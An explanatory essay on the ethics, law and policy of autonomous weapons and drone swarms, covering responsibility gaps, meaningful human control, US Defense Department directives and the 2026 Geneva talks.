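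Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This fits Sparrow's premise better than one might expect, because Sparrow writes that someone must accept responsibility *or* be a fair person to blame. Volunteering also makes the blame less unfair. But a general who signs for everything may be unable to prevent any of it, so the signature tells grieving families who is responsible without making the attack safer.

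Nobody can trace a swarm's collective decision to any individual robot, so using a swarm may seem like a way to escape blame. When a human committee votes for a massacre, every member who voted in favour shares the guilt, but if fifty drones vote for one, neither the drones nor the swarm can be blamed, because combining machines that can't bear blame doesn't produce a group that can.

However, we can identify the person who launched all fifty drones without knowing which drone was decisive. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven make a similar point that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the outcome will be random and can't blame the coin. A commander who lets a swarm vote on its targets has likewise chosen a way of deciding, and is responsible for that choice.

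Because the robots choose by exchanging messages, investigators may not be able to reconstruct why the swarm chose as it did, especially if the drones destroyed themselves and left no record of those messages. The people involved may also have known less beforehand about how the swarm would behave. One company might have tested its recognition software and another its voting rule, while nobody tested how the two worked together in a crowded street. In that case, much of the blame belongs to the officials who approved the swarm without such a test, and a commander who received false assurances about the swarm deserves less of it.

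### Killing without understanding

According to the dignity argument, even lawful killing should involve someone who understands that a human life is at stake. A machine can't understand this, so the people it selects die as objects that matched a pattern. The argument would still apply if machines never made a mistake. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* reports a version that covers both targeted combatants and civilians put at risk by a lawful attack.

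One objection is that an artillery shell doesn't understand anything either. Its gunner may fire at a map reference and never learn who was there, and the person the shell kills is no better off than a robot's victim. In a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow defended a moral difference based on the respect or disrespect for the enemy that a weapon conveys. A 2016 response with the same title calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory".

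Artillery and autonomous weapons both involve a person who intends to kill. Defenders of the dignity argument can point out that a gunner who fires a shell means to kill the people in a certain trench, while the person who uses an autonomous weapon means to kill whoever matches its profile in a certain area. The gunner's choice is usually more specific, but that is a difference of degree. An argument that condemned every killing in which nobody thought about the individual victim would condemn much of modern warfare. Some people would accept that conclusion, but their objection would not be mainly to robots. The dignity argument also has little force against weapons that shoot down missiles.

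Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, make a stronger version of the argument. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, and soldiers sometimes choose not to. Shany and Shereshevsky retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could legally have shot the man but didn't, partly because of the trousers. An autonomous weapon would apply force whenever its programming allowed, and Shany and Shereshevsky think that losing the freedom to hold back would be a moral loss even if the weapon obeyed the law better than soldiers do.

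Critics of arguments from compassion reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by basing their case on choice itself, whatever the motive. This doesn't entirely work, because a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to shoot a prisoner, and we value that freedom largely because people sometimes use it well.

Their argument also applies only where a person could have seen the target. A drone pilot watching through a camera might have noticed the trousers, but a gunner several kilometres away would never have. Autonomous drones therefore remove real opportunities for mercy when they replace drone pilots, but hardly any when they replace artillery whose gunners cannot see the target.

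### Machines without fear or anger

The best-known counterargument comes from Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor. He argues that machines might obey the law better than soldiers, who sometimes kill unlawfully out of rage, revenge or exhaustion. This argument holds only if a substantial share of wrongful killings comes from emotion or fatigue, and if machines don't add more errors than they remove.

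Suppose soldiers in one type of operation wrongly kill 100 people, 40 out of anger, fear or exhaustion and 60 because the soldiers mistook them for someone else. Robots would avoid the first 40 deaths, so they would wrongly kill fewer people overall as long as they killed fewer than 100 by mistaken identity, about 1.67 times the soldiers' 60. If anger, fear and exhaustion accounted for only 20 of the deaths, the limit would be 1.25 times the soldiers' 80.

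Nobody seems to know what share of wrongful killings stress or anger causes. Stress contributed to the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. But the strikes on the embassy in Belgrade and the school in Minab came from outdated records, and a machine that feels no stress could have made the same mistakes with the same records. These cases are a poor sample, however, because inquiries into targeting errors leave out massacres and revenge killings, where anger matters most.

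There is also little evidence on identification errors. Horowitz noted in 2016 that it was hard to gather because most of the weapons didn't exist. Some do now, but no comparison of robots and soldiers in similar combat appears to be public. The drones in Florida that proposed attacking civilian pickups are a bad sign, since telling vehicles apart is easier than telling fighters from civilians. It is reasonable to hope that robots would comply with the law better than soldiers in some tasks, but for most tasks this has not yet been shown.

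The argument for calm machines also assumes that the people in charge want the law obeyed. A calm machine follows its programming, which may be unlawful. People sent the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia to a gas station, and it seems to have followed its instructions fairly well. Soldiers can refuse an order like that, even if many don't.

Armies could prevent some crimes of anger without letting machines choose targets. For example, software could block a soldier's or pilot's shot at a listed hospital while leaving every decision to fire with a person. However, it would sometimes block a lawful shot, and it would not protect a prisoner standing in an open field.

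### Tracking and tracing

People who want to keep humans in charge often ask for "meaningful human control", a standard with no agreed definition. Some critics doubt that it adds anything. The Modern War Institute at West Point objects that the law already requires one common element of the standard, gathering enough information about the target and the weapon's effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a more exact meaning. They started from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can break the first condition by keeping someone indoors despite an excellent reason to go out. Brainwashing breaks the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat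 a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and so derive two conditions for control.

The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the system must correctly detect whether there are children at a target. If their presence gives people a reason to call off the attack, the system must change its behaviour accordingly.

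A system can get good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. Because it tracked the background instead of the animal, it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone acted in good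 faith.

This half of the account adds demanding requirements to a general duty to be well informed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six things a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether the enemy could take it over and whether the staff could switch it off in time.

Neither condition requires a person to act just before the strike, so an autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control. In 2018, however, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that weapons that start attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not meet both conditions. An attack under meaningful human control can also still be wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wanted, the attack is under meaningful human control and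 the commander is guilty.

The account is weakest in its use of the word "relevant", because someone still has to decide whose reasons count, which facts matter, and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

### Five vehicles in a field

Suppose a commander studies live video of five military trucks in an empty field and approves an attack by five drones, one for each truck. On the way, one drone crashes, and one truck drives off and parks beside a clinic. The four remaining drones exchange bids and divide up the targets again.

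Nothing unusual has to happen for this to go wrong. If each truck has a one in ten chance of moving somewhere that matters, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The four drones then have to leave out one of the five trucks. If their bids take no account of clinics and each truck is equally likely to be left out, the truck beside the clinic has a four in five chance of remaining a target.

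Attacking that truck might still be lawful, but the commander never weighed the harm to patients and staff against the advantage of destroying one truck, because there was no clinic in the field. Whether the swarm passes the tracking test depends on what it takes the approval to cover:

| What the approval covers | What the swarm does | Does it track the danger to the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| The five trucks, wherever they go | Attacks the truck beside the clinic | No |
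| The same, but that truck is now the farthest away | Leaves that truck out to save battery power | No, because distance made the difference |
| The five trucks, while they are in the field | Drops the truck that left | Partly, but it would miss an ambulance entering the field |
| The five trucks as the commander saw them | Asks again about the truck that left | Yes, if the request shows the clinic and silence means no |

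In the second case the swarm spares the clinic for the wrong reason, like the software that recognised wolves by the snow. An investigator who looked only at the result would conclude that the swarm had worked well. The same swarm would have attacked if its battery had been fresh or the clinic had been closer to the field.

The first answer changes if the commander wanted the trucks destroyed regardless of what was next to them. The swarm would then be tracking the commander's reasons, so the attack would be under control, and it might also be a crime.

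Tracing depends on what people knew before launch. The commander may have thought the approval covered five trucks *in a field*, while the engineers wrote the software so that approval follows each truck wherever it goes. If training had made this clear and the commander knew who would have to answer for it, the condition is met, even though nobody can say which drone's bid was decisive. If the engineers knew but thought it was the commander's concern, and the commander assumed the swarm would hold back, nobody meets the condition.

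A single drone that followed the truck to the clinic would have left the same gap, so the vote among the drones did not create it. But the swarm made a new choice of targets after the facts had changed, and it could do so without the commander noticing.

### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who later co-wrote the UNIDIR study of swarms, thinks people look for control in the wrong place. In a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the area, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never sees the compound and does no legal analysis.

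Whether this pilot has meaningful control is debatable. Article 36, a campaign group that helped to popularise the phrase, says that pressing a button when a computer indicates, without understanding the situation, is not enough. But Just Security treats a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and impose restrictions, so we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot does. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a journal article by Ekelhof, also denies that meaningful human control is the only or best way to describe the human role.

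Ekelhof's view is a more accurate picture of how armies work, and it rules out assuming that a person near the trigger must be in control. But distributed control can mean that everyone relies on someone else. Many people had a part in the process before the strike on the school in Minab, and none of them corrected the record. The tracing condition is a useful addition to Ekelhof's view because it requires at least one person who understands the system and expects to answer for it.

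The F-16's target was also a compound, which can't move, so the careful work done before take-off was likely to still be accurate when the bomb fell. In the five-vehicle example, the people who identified the trucks, estimated the harm and approved the attack had all finished before one truck reached the clinic, and only the drones were still choosing targets. Distributed control over a swarm like that would require part of the human process to continue after launch, with someone watching the field who can remove a truck from the list. If the link might fail, the commander would need to order the drones in advance not to attack any truck that leaves the field.

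## What military policy and international talks require now

In the five-truck example, no rule written for autonomous weapons clearly required the commander to protect a truck that left the field. The law of armed conflict applies to the attack, and American forces must also follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. But no treaty regulates autonomous weapons as a class, and most of the newer documents are plans, drafts or agreements to keep talking.

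| Text | Status on December 5, 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | In force | All states and their forces, though not every state has joined every treaty |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest public version | US Department of Defense |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Signed June 5, 2026 | US defence and intelligence agencies |
| US targeting doctrine | Approved in April 2026, unpublished | Guides US commanders |
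| Senate draft on autonomous weapons | Not law | Nobody |
| Geneva expert group's report | Adopted September 4, 2026 | Nobody |
| UN committee resolution | Approved in October 2026 | Nobody |
| Decision to develop an instrument | Agreed November 21, 2026 | Gives the expert group a task but limits no weapons |

### Which American weapons need special approval

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, although news reports often suggest that it does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "human judgment" means that people are involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that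 they control it manually.

The US government said in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility is sensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone over a town. But it makes it hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule, because there is no fixed level to measure it against.

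The Pentagon also requires tests to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request the operator's input. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. This requirement, kept from the 2012 version of the policy, is especially important for swarms. All these requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

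Autonomous weapons generally need two further approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before soldiers receive it, the same group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The table shows how these rules apply to five kinds of swarm.

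| What the swarm does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Divides up a tank formation that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Intercepts a mass of drones attacking a staffed base, under an operator's supervision | Autonomous, for local defence | No |
| Stalls vehicle engines with a non-lethal beam | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
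| Scans an area without carrying weapons | Outside the directive | No |

The first swarm is exempt from review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to choose its own targets. Many drones can do more than their users allow. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company markets them as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under the directive, a weapon with an autonomous mode would still need review even if, in practice, an operator approves each attack.

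The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", although Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so trials such as Swarm Forge can take place before the second approval. An approved weapon needs a new review only if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially.

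Nobody outside the government knows how often officials have used this review process. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed developing any lethal autonomous weapons that would require the review. It must report to Congress every year until 2029 on any it has approved and deployed.

### A swarm that divides up its own targets

The directive classifies drones by who selected the targets, not by how the drones divide them up. If an operator selects five particular trucks, drones that bid for them count as semi-autonomous, as does a single missile that homes in on one truck. This is mostly reasonable, because the worst mistakes come from putting the wrong thing on the target list.

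The directive works less well when the situation changes. If one of the five trucks the operator selected parks beside a clinic, it is still a selected target. If the commander intended the attack to stay within the field, the drones must break off or ask. If the commander never considered that trucks might leave, there is no intention to compare the attack with, and the directive offers little help beyond its general duty to use weapons with care and within the law. A swarm that replaced the missing truck with a similar one nearby would be choosing a new target and would need the senior review.

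Responsibility can also become unclear. In the case of the tank formation that scatters before a swarm arrives, an article in Just Security expresses doubt that the commander who approved the original formation as a target could be held responsible if the swarm then broke the law. It may be right, philosophically, that whoever launched the swarm chose a way of deciding, but a court would need more than that to convict.

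The testing rules are harder to reconcile with swarms that learn. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon has to test further changes to its software, and the Congressional Research Service interprets this to include changes made by machine learning. Swarm Forge officials wanted drones that could change which objects they recognise while on a mission, but nobody could retest such a swarm in flight. Engineers might test a fixed range of permitted changes beforehand, which would satisfy the rule but make the swarm much less adaptable.

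Another gap is software that runs outside the drones. If one program on the ground assigns targets to a hundred drones, each drone may look like a homing munition that only attacks the target it is given. CSIS proposes counting such software as an autonomous weapon, which would close the gap. But it also suggests covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That much broader definition could include a program that only compiles lists for people to approve, and the review would then have to cover most of the software in a modern headquarters.

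### The update that was due in September

In June, the president ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline for the revision was September 3.

Three months later, no updated directive appears to be public, nor any announcement of one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it, so nobody outside can say what has changed. The department cleared the 2023 version for public release. The law gives it 30 days to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change and explain the reasons, so at least some legislators should learn of a revision. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public.

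The memorandum gives some indication of the revision's intended direction, which is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. All AI the agencies adopt should be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". This is a weaker standard than prior approval, because a supervisor could meet it by recalling a swarm after its first bad strike, when people had already been hit.

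The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment." It makes commanders accountable at every level, but in a passage about constitutional rights and civil liberties, not the choice of targets. Neither point shows that the Pentagon will drop the phrase from the directive, and the memorandum requires AI to comply with existing law and policy.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary with his concerns a week after the president signed the memorandum. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that an enemy might provoke such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had rushed into service. An ally might then close its bases to American forces. These risks give armies selfish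 reasons to want control over their weapons.

### What the targeting doctrine foresees

According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor. It also states that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select targets by itself.

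The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the official was describing the present, while the doctrine's remarks come from a chapter about the future and authorise nothing today. But the official's "always" was not a promise about the next generation of weapons. Even for the present, the reply is accurate only if "AI" excludes older automation, since the Phalanx gun already selects its own targets.

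For a swarm, "AI initiates, people monitor" would give the operator a veto, so any attack the operator had no time to check would go ahead. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't contain them. The public can't easily judge how serious the warning is, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own rules

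In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare look at how the Pentagon builds AI weapons and tools. It surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects about the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

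Ten projects are too few to generalise from, some were at an early stage, and the published account doesn't identify which ones, if any, were autonomous weapons. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon can pass the second senior review. The office that helps to teach these principles is also short of staff. It was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and three people would find it hard to advise 300 projects in any depth.

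Congress may turn some of the policy into law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes rules that would go further than the directive in some respects. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and allow human operators to supervise them and intervene. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

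The requirement to keep records might be the most useful one for swarms, because their choices are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Each drone would have to send its bids and messages somewhere that survives the attack, though jamming could prevent this.

However, the same draft urges the Pentagon to make the most of these weapons, and the House version leaves more of the details to the department. The bill was still unfinished on November 17 and its future was uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

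### A new command and a dispute with Anthropic

On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technological change. Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command.

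The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating and January 7 for sending the president a choice of commander. Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president could create it under existing law, though it may need Congress for the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. Political support looks shaky, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

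The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The mission does not cover who may approve an attack, so it does not change the directive's rules. It could still affect practice, because officials who must deliver thousands of drones by a deadline will probably be less patient with a slow review than officials without that pressure.

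The dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was about who sets the limits on military use of its models. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but said today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon.

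In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. A US appeals court has since upheld the company's blacklisting, according to a C4ISRNET headline. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces fight. But its position makes limits on use depend more on the law and the directive, and the directive would allow the use that Anthropic refused if the weapon passed review.

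### What the talks in Geneva agreed

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. An expert group worked on the elements of a possible instrument from 2024 to 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4.

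The central phrase in the drafts was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An earlier version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), combined it with several prohibitions. States could not use autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and could not make or acquire weapons that are impossible to use lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Most of this restates existing law. The wording may have changed since, because UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three later drafts before the final report.

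The phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also leaves out the word "meaningful", and critics at the September session held an event about the retreat from that word. During the drafting, the chair moved the phrase from a part about existing law to one about duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The move could suggest that the phrase creates a new duty, but in a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegation said that the final report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase.

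States therefore seem to have agreed on the wording partly because each can interpret it in its own way. One government might accept a swarm that chooses which trucks to attack because a commander chose the area and the time, while another might reject it because nobody looked at the trucks.

A dispute over the verb "identify" could matter even more for swarms. The chair restored the word to the description of what an autonomous weapon does, alongside "select and engage". Suppose a person identifies 30 vehicles as military and a swarm selects five of them to attack. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to count as autonomous, this swarm would not count, even though it made the final choice. Some participants feared the word would narrow the definition in this way, and the chair added a paragraph to address their concern.

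Outside the expert group, support for a treaty is broad. In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution that calls for negotiating an instrument. Fewer are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted just over 70 such states in August.

The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. On November 21, the convention's members instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

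The Red Cross's disappointment seems justified. The states postponed the most important question, and because decisions require consensus, opponents of a treaty can block one in 2028 just as they could in November. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it. Supporters could take the treaty to the General Assembly or negotiate it among themselves, but some of the countries that build the most drones might not take part.

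### What the major powers want

The United States and Russia oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. In a 2018 paper, the United States also argued that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and so endanger fewer civilians. It prefers voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 political declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by late 2024.

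Existing law forbids attacking civilians with a swarm, but it doesn't specify how long a commander may leave a swarm unsupervised or how large an area it may search. Supporters of new rules argue that the law has gaps in accountability because its duties fall on states and people, not machines. A badly written treaty could ban a drone that would kill fewer civilians than a bomb, but a fixed limit on area or time would give investigators something definite to check.

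China has spoken more favourably of a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 position paper for the talks listed five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons that armies probably wouldn't want, and almost any swarm with a recall command would fall outside it.

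Russia's definition is narrow in another way. Its papers for the talks have described lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without an operator. That wording might exclude the V2U, because a drone that destroys itself on its target is arguably ordnance. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed a middle course that would outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. A swarm that a commander launches into a chosen area would probably be regulated rather than banned, and the limits on its use would depend on the regulations adopted.

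### What the Red Cross would forbid

The ICRC's proposals give clearer answers than any of these. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it has recommended since 2021:

- limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
- limiting how long, over how wide an area and on what scale a force may use the weapon
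- using it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- ensuring that a person can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off

The first prohibition could cover a swarm with emergent coordination if nobody can predict what it will attack. The second would cover a drone that searches for human activity, as the V2U apparently does. Neither prohibition would ban drones that bid for trucks among themselves, but the limits would restrict them. The limit on area and, because of the clinic, the rule against operating near civilians would each protect the truck that left the field. Both would apply even if the commander had not thought of that possibility.

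The limits would make autonomous weapons less useful to a military. If a force could use them only away from civilians, it could hardly use them in a town, and an enemy could take advantage of this by staying there. The rule on targets would also exclude ordinary trucks that an army has taken over, because only their use makes them military, so the five trucks would qualify as targets only if they were military models. The restriction on use near civilians seems worth accepting for a swarm that nobody can call back, but it is harder to defend for one that an operator is watching.

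Verification would be difficult under any of these proposals because a software update can let drones that once waited for approval choose their own targets. Inspectors can't detect that change by counting drones the way they count missiles. A treaty could at least require states to record what their swarms attacked and why, as the Senate draft would require of the Pentagon, so that investigators could examine the records after a strike.
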